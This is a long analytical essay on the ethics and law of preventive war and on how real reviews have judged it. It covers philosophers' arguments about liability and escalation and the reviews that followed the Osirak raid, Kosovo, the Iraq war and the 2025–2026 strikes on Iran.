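Lee (2007), *Preventive Intervention*, argues that a state may not attack another because it expects a war, just as the police may not lock a man up because they expect him to rob a bank next year. He adds that authorisation does not remove the wrong, and that if the UN approved a preventive attack on a member state, it would resemble a legislature that had legalised preventive detention.

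An obvious reply is that a citizen who fears an attack can call the police, but a state cannot. Lee answers that people would have a right against preventive violence even if there were no police. McMahan, in *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent*, describes a case that makes this hard to believe. You have an illness that will temporarily paralyse you in about a week. An old enemy tells you he will kill you while you are helpless, and in his house you find a diary with detailed plans. He convinces the police that you are delusional, and only one hospital can keep you alive. McMahan thinks you may kill him now if that is the only way to save yourself, even though the attack is days away.

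McMahan contrasts this with the case of a five-year-old who has a rare combination of genes. More than 99 percent of people with it become serial killers, whatever treatment they receive. McMahan accepts that society might have to lock the child away for life, but he compares this to quarantine. Unlike the enemy with the diary, who lost his protection against harm by what he did, the child still has that protection. The danger he poses overrides it, so society owes him compensation that it would not owe a convicted murderer.

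An accurate prediction is therefore not enough for liability. If a state has done nothing wrong, even the best imaginable procedure would put it in the child's position. Under the 2004 scheme, the attackers pay compensation only if the review goes against them. By this reasoning, they would owe compensation to any innocent people they had harmed, even if the review found that they were right about the threat.

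McMahan also thinks an intention can create liability without any plans. An enemy who has merely resolved to kill you and told you so has already raised your risk of death, and McMahan thinks you may defend yourself against him. Lee objects that the law rightly refuses to punish thought crimes, partly because people can change their minds. This objection is weaker against self-defence than against punishment, since a victim who waits to see whether the enemy changes his mind may not survive.

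The disagreement makes little practical difference in cases between states. McMahan admits that these cases would be easy only with an infallible "intentionometer", and a government consists of many officials whose aims conflict. He suggests counting how many of the predictions about states' behaviour in last month's newspapers came true.

### How far does the conspiracy analogy go?

Buchanan answers objections like Lee's by arguing, as Banta reports, that a target can be liable now because it is "wrongfully imposing a dire risk", even if the harm itself would come much later. This excludes wars fought merely to preserve a favourable balance of power. Buchanan and Keohane also draw an analogy with criminal conspiracy, where the police can act before the robbers reach the bank. *The Preventive Use of Force* cites legal textbooks on crimes that consist of preparing for another crime.

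Most of the difficulty is in deciding when a risk is imposed "wrongfully". The United States and the Soviet Union imposed a dire risk on each other for decades, and if risk alone created liability, either could legitimately have attacked the other. McMahan raises a similar problem about the case for war against Iraq in 2003. The Bush administration cited Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction, its recent aggressive wars and its hostile rhetoric, and critics pointed out that the same three claims were true of the United States.

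Lee thinks conspiracy law supports his side, because a defendant is guilty only after taking some action to carry out the intention. McMahan reads the law the same way. The action may be slight, and in many legal systems the agreement itself is enough, but somebody must have agreed to commit a crime.

A cabinet that has decided to invade its neighbour next year fits this description well. Staff officers who draft a contingency plan do not, since armed forces routinely plan for wars they hope never to fight. A secret weapons programme is harder to classify, because the government may want the weapon either to attack or to deter an attack. Acquiring a weapon is not in itself a conspiracy to use it.

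McMahan has a better way to deal with weapons programmes, which relies on an earlier offence. He imagines a violent husband who is holding his wife captive and will leave for a year's military service in two days. Two days of captivity alone would not justify killing him. But the captivity makes him liable to defensive force and increases the danger that he will kill her, so McMahan thinks she may kill him in his sleep if that is her only safe way out. Tax evasion by the husband would not count, because it has nothing to do with the danger.

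The same reasoning could apply to a state. If Iraq had possessed the weapons in 2003, it would have been violating the 1991 ceasefire and defying the UN, and the weapons would have been part of the danger. McMahan thinks war would have been disproportionate to the breach alone, but might have been proportionate to the breach and the threat together. He suggests analysing Egypt's 1967 closure of the Straits of Tiran in the same way.

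This gives institutions a larger role than Lee allows. A vote cannot make a state liable for something it did innocently. But if a body with real authority has already banned a weapon or ordered inspections, a government's refusal to comply can make it liable, since it had a fair chance to do otherwise. The order has to come first, and the body has to be entitled to give it. A coalition could not make its rival liable by ordering it to disarm while the coalition's members kept their own weapons.

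Even if the analogy with conspiracy were a good one, it would justify much less than war. Police arrest suspected conspirators, and a court hears their defence before it convicts them. Lee points out that the body reviewing an attacker's case under the 2004 scheme would not be a court. It might develop into one, but he thinks that distant prospect does not give states a legal basis for intervening now. War also kills people who took no part in the conspiracy, and the police would not be entitled to shoot a company's employees because its directors were conspiring to commit murder.

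### Soldiers and civilians who have done no wrong

In most preventive wars, the attacker mainly kills people who did not make the plans the war is meant to stop. In his comment on Doyle's lectures, McMahan imagines a government secretly planning to start an unjust war in a year. Its soldiers are training at their bases and know nothing about the plan. The leaders may be liable, but suppose that killing them would only bring equally hostile successors to power, so that only attacking the army could prevent the war.

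McMahan rejects the argument that wars take place between states, so the leaders' guilt makes the whole state liable. That argument would make every civilian a legitimate target too. Wearing a uniform isn't enough to make someone liable either. If an American soldier walked onto a Swedish base today and killed a Swedish soldier, that would be murder. It also isn't enough that the soldiers will attack later. In a long war against a country with universal conscription, that is equally true of its high-school students, and nobody thinks they are legitimate targets while they are still in school.

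McMahan's solution is that soldiers share responsibility for the threat if two conditions hold. They must have chosen to enlist, or at least allowed the army to conscript them, and so committed themselves to obeying orders, and their leaders must in fact be planning an unjust war. The soldiers are then responsible even if they are unaware of the threat and joined for good reasons, which McMahan calls bad moral luck. Soldiers in a neighbouring country with a long record of aggression would not be liable if their leaders had quietly given up aggression.

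McMahan acknowledges that this does not make every soldier liable. The army may have forced some to join practically at gunpoint, some would refuse to fight in an unjust war, and others will have left before the war starts. If a fifth of an army of 100,000 leaves each year, about 20,000 of its current soldiers will be gone when a war planned for next year begins. The attacker cannot tell which soldiers are not liable, so it will knowingly kill some of them. McMahan adds that the soldiers who would refuse or retire have still given their adversaries reason to expect them to fight, so it isn't obvious that they could complain.

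Liability also comes in degrees, which affects proportionality. Someone who volunteers for the army of an aggressive dictatorship can expect orders to fight an unjust war, while someone who joins the army of a peaceful democracy cannot. A threat just grave enough to justify attacking the dictatorship's soldiers would therefore not justify attacking the democracy's. This restricts preventive war much less than Lee's objection does. McMahan concludes that a preventive war can be just in principle, but that the case for one will very rarely succeed in practice.

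According to Lister, Buchanan gives a long defence of attacking many soldiers, especially if they first get a chance to surrender. Such a warning would be fairer to the soldiers, but it would also give their government time to move the targeted weapons. Lister is more troubled that Buchanan gives no careful attention to civilian deaths. He compares the argument to defences of torture that begin by assuming a ticking bomb and a prisoner who certainly knows where it is. In a real preventive war, the attacker can be nearly certain that civilians will die, but much less certain that the war is necessary.

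### Would a permission cause too many wars?

David Luban's main objection to preventive war is that a general permission for it would make wars too frequent and too routine. This objection does not depend on anyone's innocence. *Preventive War* (Luban 2004) defends the ban on striking first because the ban prevents wars, not because it protects state sovereignty.

In *Preemption, Prevention and Predation* (2005), Shue uses an idea from the economist Thomas Schelling to explain how this could lead to the hall of mirrors that Koh described. A rival that may strike first is a threat, which gives the other side grounds to strike.

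Suppose that starting a war does a state 40 units of harm, suffering a surprise attack does 100, and peace does none. The state does better to strike if it thinks the chance of an attack is above 40 percent. When both rivals accept a ban on striking first, each may put that chance at 10 percent. The expected harm from waiting is then only 10 units, so both wait, and each one's restraint reassures the other. Without the ban, each may put the chance at 50 percent. The expected harm from waiting is then 50 units, so both do better to strike, even if neither wanted a war.

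Lee adds that one preventive war can encourage others in two ways. It sets a precedent, which reduces the criticism the next attacker can expect. It also gives states that want to conquer territory a pretext, since they can call the conquest prevention. He quotes the international lawyer Mary Ellen O'Connell, who warned in 2002 that an American example would legally justify attacks by Russia on Georgia and by Azerbaijan on Armenia, among others.

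Luban makes an exception for serious threats from rogue states. He excludes threats to a country's economic interest in a rising standard of living, and threats whose gravity is unrelated to the target's deliberate actions, because including them would justify too many wars. Requiring deliberate action brings something like liability back into an argument about consequences.

Shue's analysis gives reason to doubt this exception. He accepts that Schelling's objection does not apply to what he calls predatory terrorists, who will try to kill their enemies whatever those enemies do, so announcing a plan to attack them cannot make them more dangerous. But he warns that if the policy is vague, or if its targets include others, people who would have left the attacker alone gain a reason to strike first. Many rogue states seem to be among those people. Doyle thinks the prospect of retaliation deterred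 Saddam Hussein from using chemical weapons against American forces, which implies that Saddam, at least, adjusted his behaviour to that of his enemies.

Buchanan answers that institutions change the effect of permitting preventive force. In the situation Shue describes, each state judges its own case and strikes without notice, whereas under the 2004 scheme a state must persuade others in public before it strikes. Buchanan concedes that the fear of too many wars is a reason for great caution, but denies that it is conclusive. In the numerical example, rivals who expected a public hearing before any attack might lower their estimates from 50 percent to 20 percent, and both would go back to waiting.

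The hearing could have the opposite effect on the state it concerns. A government that watches the Council debate an attack on its territory may decide that the chance of war has risen well above 40 percent, and strike while it still can. The reassurance also depends on rivals trusting each other to use the procedure. Lee argues that if states had little respect for international authority, they would treat an authorised preventive war as a precedent for unauthorised ones. In 2007 he judged that respect fairly low and did not expect new institutions to raise it much.

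### The case for bright lines

Lee has another argument against conditional permissions to use force. He thinks rules on force often succeed because they draw bright lines, as "no first use" does. A permission that applies only when the threat is grave enough requires controversial judgements, which governments tend to make in their own favour. Suppose the rule allows an attack when the chance of aggression is above 50 percent, and governments habitually double the true figure. A rival with a 26 percent chance of attacking then becomes a permitted target. The same exaggeration would make no difference under a ban on first use, which applies whatever the probability.

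But Lee doesn't hold to that ban consistently, since he accepts that a state may sometimes pre-empt an attack that has begun but not yet landed. A strict no-first-use rule would have forbidden the Americans to shoot down the planes on their way to Pearl Harbor. Allowing that exception requires somebody to judge whether an attack has begun, and the long dispute over Egypt's intentions in 1967 suggests how unclear that can be. His rule is still clearer than one that permits force to prevent distant threats, but the difference is one of degree.

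Procedures can also supply clear tests. Governments that disagree about a secret weapons programme can all see whether the Council voted for war and whether the attacker signed its contract. The judgement about the threat can still be biased, but the voting states make it instead of the attacker. This helps if those states neither share the attacker's fears nor depend on it for money and protection.

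Fabre would keep the Security Council's monopoly on authorising force, but have a different body determine whether force is warranted. States that want a war, or want to block one, would then have less control over the factual finding. The Council could still ignore the finding, although Fabre would also have failures to intervene reviewed afterwards.

A defender of preventive war might instead appeal to what Walzer calls a supreme emergency, a danger so extreme that it overrides the usual rules. Lee replies that Walzer's doctrine concerns how a state may fight, not when it may start a war, and that it requires a much greater danger than a rogue state's weapons would normally pose. Banta cites the political theorist Jean Bethke Elshtain, who compares preventive war to a supreme emergency but wants it to remain a temporary exception. Nobody would then license such a war in advance, but an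 impartial review could still examine whether the emergency had been real.

### The 2003 war, if the United States had followed the scheme

In *Justifying Preventive Force*, Buchanan and Keohane replied to Lee that a proper process could justify preventive force. Banta tests this claim on an imagined version of the 2003 Iraq war in which the threat is real and most governments trust American motives. He thinks Buchanan and Keohane's scheme would have done little about the shortage of troops, because announcing the 500,000 needed to govern Iraq would have made the war look like a conquest.

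A hearing in New York would not have changed the invasion as Iraqis experienced it, either. In polls in the following year, most said they were glad that Saddam was gone but very sceptical of American intentions. Many American soldiers expected to leave within months, and their commanders ordered them not to stop the looting, which wrecked nearly every ministry and industrial plant. Banta cites the political scientists David Hendrickson and Robert Tucker, who thought that even a plan designed to deal with disorder would have left a gap between the collapse of the Iraqi state and the arrival of enough troops. Saddam had also released an estimated 100,000 prisoners before the invasion. The Sunni insurgency grew, and the bombing of a Shiite shrine in February 2006 set off much wider sectarian killing.

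Banta concludes that most of the post-war harm would probably have remained. That seems right if the invasion still went ahead, but he may underestimate the chance that a good hearing would have prevented it. The US State Department's long study, the Future of Iraq Project, had described many of the difficulties the occupation would face, but according to Banta, key officials preferred to read about the successful occupations of Germany and Japan. If the Council had demanded a plan for the occupation as well as evidence of the threat, other governments could have asked why the planned force was so small. The United States would have had to defend either sending too few troops or sending a force that looked like an army of conquest. The Council might then have refused to approve the war, and a refusal on those grounds would count as a success for the scheme.

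Banta also thinks the preventive war caused more harm than waiting would have, even if terrorists had used Iraqi weapons to kill large numbers of Americans and the United States had then invaded in self-defence. It is hard to see why, since the later invasion would also have broken the Iraqi state and needed half a million soldiers.

But his conclusion does not need that claim, because the terrorist attack was never certain. Suppose the attack would have killed 100,000 people, and that an invasion before or after it would lead to 500,000 deaths, the estimate Banta uses for the actual war. Preventive war then leads to 500,000 deaths, while the expected deaths from waiting are 600,000 multiplied by the chance of the attack. On these numbers, preventive war is expected to save lives only if that chance is above 83 percent. This calculation leaves out the people Saddam's government would have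 killed if it had stayed in power, and including them would lower the threshold. Even then, showing that the chance was above the threshold would take much better evidence than governments usually have about a threat years away.

Iraq was also unusually hard to occupy, after years of war, sanctions and misrule. Buchanan has suggested that outsiders are more likely to succeed in imposing democracy under conditions such as a history of democracy and a total defeat that the regime brought on itself. Germany and Japan met the second condition, but few targets of a preventive war would, because the attacker strikes before the regime has started the war that others fear.

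### Does this count against limited strikes?

A strike on a single installation leaves the target's government, army and police in place, so Banta's argument about troop numbers does not apply. Lee thinks such strikes are easier to defend than wars for regime change. They violate a state's territorial integrity, which he considers less important than its right to a government of its own, and they usually do less direct harm.

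The problem of innocent soldiers is also smaller. McMahan thinks there is a very strong case that Israel's raid on Osirak in 1981 was legitimate, partly because Israel aimed at the reactor and timed the raid to avoid casualties. Most accounts still say the raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and one French civilian. McMahan also relies on evidence of Iraqi intentions, including a Baghdad newspaper's assurance that the reactor was meant for use against "the Zionist enemy" and not against Iran. That is some evidence of a hostile purpose, but much weaker than a diary full of plans.

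Limited strikes also achieve less because, as Lee points out, a regime left in power can rebuild what it has lost. Iraq pursued nuclear weapons in secret after the raid. The benefit may be only a few years' delay, which is useful if something better can happen in that time, but much less valuable than removing the threat. Lee's worry about precedent remains, since a successful raid may encourage other governments to try something larger.

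The greatest danger is that the target retaliates and the strike becomes a war. Suppose a raid will kill 100 people and has a 2 percent chance of starting a war that kills 100,000. The expected toll is 2,100 deaths, 2,000 of them from a war that probably won't happen. If no war followed, a commission that counted the dead would find 100. To judge whether the raid was proportionate, it would also have to estimate the risk of war from what the attacker knew when it gave the order.

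## What have real reviews of preventive claims achieved?

No state has signed a contract like the one Buchanan and Keohane proposed, with money in escrow and a promise to admit investigators. But parts of their scheme do exist. The Security Council held nine meetings on Israel's raid on Osirak, a commission of private citizens judged NATO's war over Kosovo, and three governments ordered inquiries into the case for invading Iraq. The Israeli and American attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026 have so far led to letters to the Council but very little review.

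### The Council's ruling on Osirak

Israel bombed the reactor on 7 June 1981, and the UN Security Council ruled on the raid twelve days later. The Council first heard from Israel, Iraq and Sigvard Eklund, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. All fifteen members, including the United States, then voted for *Resolution 487 (1981)*. They condemned the raid as a clear violation of the UN Charter, told Israel not to repeat it, and asked Israel to open its nuclear facilities to the IAEA. They also considered Iraq "entitled to appropriate redress".

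The Council never decided whether Israel was right about the reactor, and didn't need to, because its members thought the raid illegal either way. They noted the IAEA's testimony that inspections in Iraq had gone satisfactorily so far, but Israel feared what Iraq would do once the reactor was running. Under the 2004 scheme, whether Israel was right would have been the main question.

The Council also named no sum, no deadline and no way of collecting the redress. That November the UN General Assembly went further in *Resolution 36/27*, demanding "prompt and adequate compensation". United Nations University's *Iraq (nuclear installations) (1981)* (2024) gives the vote as 109 to 2, with 34 abstentions. Israel and the United States voted against. In 1984 Iraq's delegate complained to the General Assembly that the Council's resolution "still stands unimplemented". In *Resolution 41/12* (1986),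 the Assembly expressed deep concern at Israel's refusal to comply and repeated that Iraq deserved compensation, but Israel never paid.

Israel did incur some material penalties. In September 1981 the IAEA's General Conference, in which all its member states vote, condemned the raid and suspended the agency's technical assistance to Israel. The United States, Israel's main ally, had been withholding sixteen fighter-bombers since 10 June, but President Reagan released them in August, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Reagan allows delivery of fighters to Israel*. That delay was partly a response to a separate Israeli air raid on Beirut.

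The Council can collect compensation when the attacker cannot refuse. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, a UN commission took a share of Iraq's oil revenue and paid the victims about $52 billion. Iraq had lost the war and was under sanctions, whereas Israel in 1981 was undefeated and had an ally with a veto. Escrow is meant to secure compensation from attackers that could otherwise refuse to pay.

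### Did the raid slow Iraq down?

For years many American officials believed that the raid had kept Iraq from having a nuclear weapon in the 1991 Gulf War. The political scientist Dan Reiter disputes this in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, arguing that the reactor was a poor source of plutonium and that outsiders would have noticed any attempt to use it for a bomb.

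An advanced bomb needs about 5 kilograms of plutonium, and a cruder one needs more. Israel estimated that the reactor could produce 8 kilograms a year, enough for an advanced bomb in under eight months. The French estimate was 4 kilograms, or fifteen months, and Iraq's own was 2 kilograms, or two and a half years. The CIA's estimate of about 1 kilogram implies five years. These estimates hold only if nobody stopped the Iraqis. To divert enough plutonium for one bomb, they would have had to move highly radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. French technicians worked at the site every day, and France could have cut off the fuel it supplied.

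The raid also seems to have made Saddam Hussein more determined. He brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, a leading physicist who had been in prison, and told him to build a weapon in secret. According to Reiter, the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that the IAEA could confirm that Osirak was in ruins, while the scientists worked on enriching uranium elsewhere, out of the inspectors' sight.

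Reiter considers Jeremy Tamsett's defence of the raid the best available. Tamsett points out that Iraq still had no bomb in 1991, and argues that losing the reactor forced the Iraqis to switch from plutonium to uranium enrichment, which proved too difficult for them. Reiter replies that Tamsett's figure for the reactor's output, 25 kilograms of plutonium a year, is about three times the Israeli estimate, and that Iraq had not worked out how to detonate and deliver a bomb by 1991 anyway. The lack of a bomb in 1991 is therefore weak evidence of the raid's effect.

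Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) uses new Iraqi sources and reaches a mixed verdict. She agrees with Tamsett that enrichment was a slower and harder route to a weapon. But she finds that the raid set off a covert weapons programme that had not existed before, and that ten years later Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability. Her account is harsher on the raid than Reiter's in one respect, since he reports that Saddam had already ordered his scientists in 1979 to build a weapon. His source is a memoir by Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi physicist whom a former weapons inspector accused of exaggerating his experiences.

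Israel was probably right that Saddam wanted nuclear weapons, since in 1975 he had publicly called the purchase of the French reactors the first step towards an Arab atomic weapon. But Israel was probably wrong about how soon this reactor could provide one. Reiter's case for inspections is weaker for the years after 1989, because Iraq had agreed to admit French technicians only until then. The IAEA would afterwards have had to catch any diversion with less help.

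Most of this evidence became available only after Iraq had lost two more wars and its scientists had begun publishing memoirs. A commission visiting Iraq in 1981 could have measured the reactor and estimated its output, but not accounted for the secret programme that Iraq had only just begun in response to the raid.

### The Kosovo commission

NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999 to stop Serbian forces from killing and expelling ethnic Albanians in Kosovo. That August the Swedish prime minister, Göran Persson, announced an independent commission on the conflict. According to SourceWatch's *Independent International Commission on Kosovo*, he invited the South African judge Richard Goldstone and the Swedish politician Carl Tham to lead it, with the informal endorsement of the UN Secretary-General. The other members served as private individuals. Sweden was not in NATO at the time, so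 the commission was more independent than one appointed by a belligerent.

In October 2000 the commissioners reported that the war was illegal but legitimate. It was illegal because the Security Council had not authorised it, and they considered it legitimate because the governments involved had exhausted diplomacy and the war freed most of Kosovo's people from a long period of oppression. They also criticised NATO for assuming that a short bombing campaign would make the Yugoslav president, Slobodan Milošević, give in. Serbian forces drove out more than 800,000 people during the bombing. The commissioners thought the bombing had made these expulsions feasible but had not provoked them.

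This was a good retrospective review. The commissioners examined the justification and the results separately, and criticised the conduct of a war whose purpose they approved. But nobody had agreed to accept their findings, and they could not impose penalties.

The verdict is also a poor precedent for preventive force. Serbian forces had been attacking Albanian villages since 1998, so the commissioners could establish the wrong that NATO claimed to be stopping. International troops controlled Kosovo after June 1999, and investigators could visit the sites and interview survivors. A state that attacks a suspected weapons programme cannot offer comparable evidence, because the harm it fears has not happened. It could argue that diplomacy had been exhausted, which was the commissioners' first reason for calling the war legitimate, but not that it had ended an existing oppression, which was their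 second.

### Four inquiries into the Iraq war

The invasion of Iraq in March 2003 led to the most thorough reviews that any preventive claim has received:

| Inquiry | Who appointed it | Access | Time after invasion | Main findings | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq Survey Group | US Defense Department and CIA, 2003 | Iraqi sites, captured files, prisoners | 18 months | No weapons stockpiles, no revived nuclear programme | None |
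| Butler review | British government, 2004 | British intelligence files and officials, in private | 16 months | Evidence too thin for the certainty ministers expressed, but no deliberate distortion | None |
| Davids committee | Dutch prime minister, 2009 | Cabinet minutes, legal advice, ministers and officials | Almost 7 years | No sound legal mandate, parliament not fully informed | None |
| Chilcot inquiry | British prime minister, 2009 | British government files, and witnesses it could not compel | 13 years | War was not a last resort, threat presented with unjustified certainty | None |

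The Iraq Survey Group answered the simplest question, whether the weapons existed. It had more than a thousand staff, mostly American, with some British and Australian. Its first leader, David Kay, told the US Senate in January 2004 that "we were almost all wrong". His successor, Charles Duelfer, reported that September that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and had not restarted its nuclear programme. Looters had stripped many sites before the group reached them, but it held most of the senior Iraqi officials who would have known about any weapons.

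Duelfer also concluded that Saddam had wanted to rebuild his weapons once the UN lifted its sanctions. President Bush quickly cited this as support for the war. A government can always retreat in this way from claims about weapons to claims about intentions, and then to claims about what those intentions would have led to. Even an investigator with every file in Baghdad can refute only the first kind outright. The group's evidence is also useful in older disputes. Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited* (2005) quotes the group's conclusion that the 1981 raid had pushed Iraq into "a more clandestine uranium enrichment program".

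Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, examined whether the British government had been entitled to believe that Iraq had the weapons. He found that the intelligence was much weaker than the public dossier of September 2002 had suggested. For example, the dossier repeated a report that Iraq could use chemical or biological weapons within 45 minutes, without saying what kind of weapon the source had meant. Butler thought the mistakes were collective and declined to blame any individual. He even asked that John Scarlett, who had been responsible for the dossier, still take up his new post as head of the foreign intelligence service.

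If Buchanan and Keohane's proposed commission had applied strict liability, Duelfer's findings would have been enough to penalise the invaders. Under a negligence rule, the commission would also have needed Butler's findings. Neither man could have done the other's job, because they had access to different secrets. Duelfer had Iraq's because an army had occupied the country, and Butler had Britain's because the prime minister agreed to hand them over.

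The Dutch inquiry concerned a government that had supported the war politically but sent no troops to the invasion. Jan Peter Balkenende, the prime minister at the time, was still in office in 2009, when leaks about the decision made it hard for him to resist an investigation. According to Statewatch's *Dutch Iraq inquiry a slap on the wrist for the government*, he asked Willibrord Davids, a former president of the Supreme Court, to form a committee and let him choose its members, who included opponents of the war and others who were more hawkish. According to Dutch News' *No legal basis for Iraq war, says report* (2010), Davids told reporters that ministers and civil servants had cooperated fully and that political judgement was up to parliament.

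The committee rejected the government's legal argument. Ministers had relied on Resolution 1441, in which the Security Council gave Iraq a final opportunity to disarm. The committee held that the resolution "cannot reasonably be interpreted" as authorising individual states to use force (DW, *Dutch Iraq inquiry*, 2010). One of its main conclusions was that the government had not fully informed parliament, especially about an American request for military support (NRC Handelsblad, *Dutch Commission Finds No Legal Justification for Iraq War*, 2010).

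Its finding on intelligence matters most for the 2004 scheme. The Dutch services were more cautious about Iraq's weapons than the British and Americans were, but ministers gave their view less weight, according to Dutch News' *UN resolution 'not a mandate for Iraq invasion'* (2010). Buchanan and Keohane want a diverse group of states to question an attacker's evidence, which protects against error only if those states judge it independently. A small country that repeats what a large ally has told it adds no evidence, even though its support looks like a second opinion. Similarly, the claim that Iraq had mobile biological laboratories rested largely on one informant in Germany, whom the CIA had not interviewed before the war and who later admitted that he had lied.

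Sir John Chilcot, a retired civil servant, led the last and longest of the inquiries. He concluded in July 2016 that Britain had joined the invasion before exhausting the peaceful options, and that ministers had presented the threat with a certainty the evidence did not justify. He called the way they had settled on a legal basis "far from satisfactory", but did not rule on whether the war was legal. He published private notes from Tony Blair to Bush, including one from July 2002 in which Blair promised to be with him "whatever". A review within two years of the invasion would probably not have published such a note, so the delay had one advantage, but by the time Chilcot reported, Blair had been out of office for nine years.

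Governments that had fought or supported the war appointed all four inquiries, so none was impartial in the sense the scheme requires. The inquiries still produced damaging findings, which is evidence against the view that only an international body could do so. It is less clear that anyone suffered consequences for those findings. George Tenet, the CIA director during the invasion, resigned in 2004 and received the Presidential Medal of Freedom that December. Bush and Blair won re-election after the first reports. Balkenende conceded that a more adequate legal mandate would have been necessary and remained prime minister until his coalition collapsed in a dispute about Afghanistan.

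After Chilcot reported, the House of Commons voted 439 to 70 against a motion calling for a further investigation of Blair's statements. In 2017 the High Court in London blocked a private prosecution of Blair because aggression is not a crime in English law. The best-known people in Britain to lose their jobs over the weapons claims were the chairman and the director-general of the BBC, who resigned in January 2004. A separate inquiry by Lord Hutton had criticised a BBC report that accused the government of exaggerating the dossier. The report did contain a serious allegation that the BBC couldn't support. But the heaviest professional penalty fell on people who had publicly doubted the government's claims, while those who had made the claims kept their positions or left with honours.

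### The letters about Iran

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, missile bases, commanders and scientists on 13 June 2025. The United States bombed nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June. The fighting stopped two days later, but Israel and the United States attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. The Security Council authorized none of these attacks.

*Identical letters dated 17 June 2025* (Danon and Sa'ar, 2025) gave the Council Israel's case four days after the first attack. Danny Danon was Israel's ambassador to the UN, and Gideon Sa'ar its foreign minister. Sa'ar wrote that Iran posed an "existential and imminent threat", that reliable intelligence had confirmed in recent months that Iran was speeding up secret work on a weapon, and that Iran planned to make 10,000 ballistic missiles within three years. He called the operation a last resort and "the last window of opportunity"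 to keep Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons. He did not mention Article 51 by number.

The claim of an imminent threat is an argument for preemption, while the claim of a closing window of opportunity is an argument for prevention. Iran's plan to make missiles over three years supports the second argument. Sa'ar had better evidence for his claim that Iran had broken its obligations, because the IAEA's board had found it in breach the day before the attack. On McMahan's reasoning, that breach could help make Iran's leaders liable. But a breach of inspection rules is not proof of a bomb, and the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said that week that the agency had no proof of a systematic Iranian effort to build one.

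The United States' *Letter dated 27 June 2025* made a weaker claim about timing. In it, the acting US representative to the UN, Dorothy Shea, invoked the collective self-defence of Israel under Article 51. She cited the danger of a "potential nuclear device" but never called an attack imminent. She relied instead on more than four decades of Iranian hostility, including the hundreds of missiles Iran fired at Israel in 2024. Collective self-defence also depends on the ally's own right to use force, so if Israel's strike was unlawful, the American claim to be defending Israel fails too.

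Ambassador Michael Waltz gave the Council a broader justification in the United States' *Letter dated 10 March 2026*, ten days into the 2026 war. He described the new operations as the latest stage of an "ongoing international armed conflict". If that is right, the United States did not need a new armed attack to justify resuming the fighting. He also argued that any analysis of "the imminence, gravity and scope of the threat" had to take account of decades of Iranian conduct. This stretches imminence much as the 2002 strategy did. A long record of hostility is evidence about a government's intentions, but it does not show that an attack is near. Just Security objected, more basically, that Article 51 requires an armed attack.

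Waltz wrote that Iran had massively expanded missile production since June 2025 to shield itself while it rebuilt its nuclear programme. He also called the June strikes "crippling". Both claims may be true, but together they suggest that the strikes gave the United States only about eight months before it thought it needed to fight again.

All three letters are two or three pages long, and none has supporting evidence attached. Article 51 doesn't require any. The governments sent them four, five and ten days after the attacks they describe. The letters are still useful as commitments, because Sa'ar and Waltz put specific claims on record, such as the 10,000 missiles, that a later investigator could compare with Iranian files.

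### Why nobody can check the nuclear claims

For now, no such investigator can get in. On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing began that morning. Seventeen months later the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Under Buchanan and Keohane's scheme, the Council could at least have asked Israel to wait for the inspection. Israel might have answered that Iran had stalled inspectors for years, but it would have had to explain what it would lose by waiting another day.

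Iran has kept inspectors out of all the bombed nuclear sites since June 2025. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to have been operating, but that Iran has not accounted for its stock of highly enriched uranium, some of it close to weapons grade. In the quarter before November 2026, the IAEA's only inspections in Iran were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of stonewalling. IAEA chief Grossi had already pressed Iran for access at a Security Council meeting in October (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026).

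Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, replied that blaming Iran for the disruption reversed cause and effect and treated the victim as the culprit (Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026)). Press TV is an Iranian state broadcaster, and Iran may have something to hide. But even an innocent government would have a reason to refuse inspections, because inspectors who located the uranium would show a future attacker where to aim, and Iran has been bombed in two consecutive years. Later review of a limited strike therefore needs a guarantee that the attacker won't use the findings to choose its next targets. Buchanan and Keohane's contract requires the attacker to admit investigators but includes no comparable protection for the state they inspect.

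Other institutions have done little to fill the gap. At an emergency Security Council meeting on 28 February 2026, summarised in the United Nations' *10112th Meeting (PM)*, Iran's delegate argued that the attack met none of the criteria for lawful self-defence. Iran had by then also fired missiles at Gulf states, which asked the Council to respond. The Council took up their complaint in *Resolution 2817 (2026)*, adopted on 11 March. In a letter that April, the Iranian Foreign Ministry protested that neither the Council nor the IAEA's board had even condemned the attacks on Iran's nuclear sites. A condemnation like that of 1981 is very unlikely, because the United States took part in the attacks and can veto it.

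The US Senate voted 53 to 47 on 27 June 2025 against a resolution that would have required congressional approval for further hostilities with Iran. President Trump reported the 2026 strikes to Congress within days, apparently without a classified annex. Such votes and reports concern the president's power to fight, which legislators can decide without finding out whether Iran was building a bomb.

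Courts are no easier to use. Neither the United States nor Israel accepts the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, so Iran would need a treaty that lets it sue them there. The International Criminal Court can't try American or Israeli citizens for aggression because neither country is a member. American judges usually dismiss challenges to military action as matters for the elected branches.

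### Did review change what governments did next?

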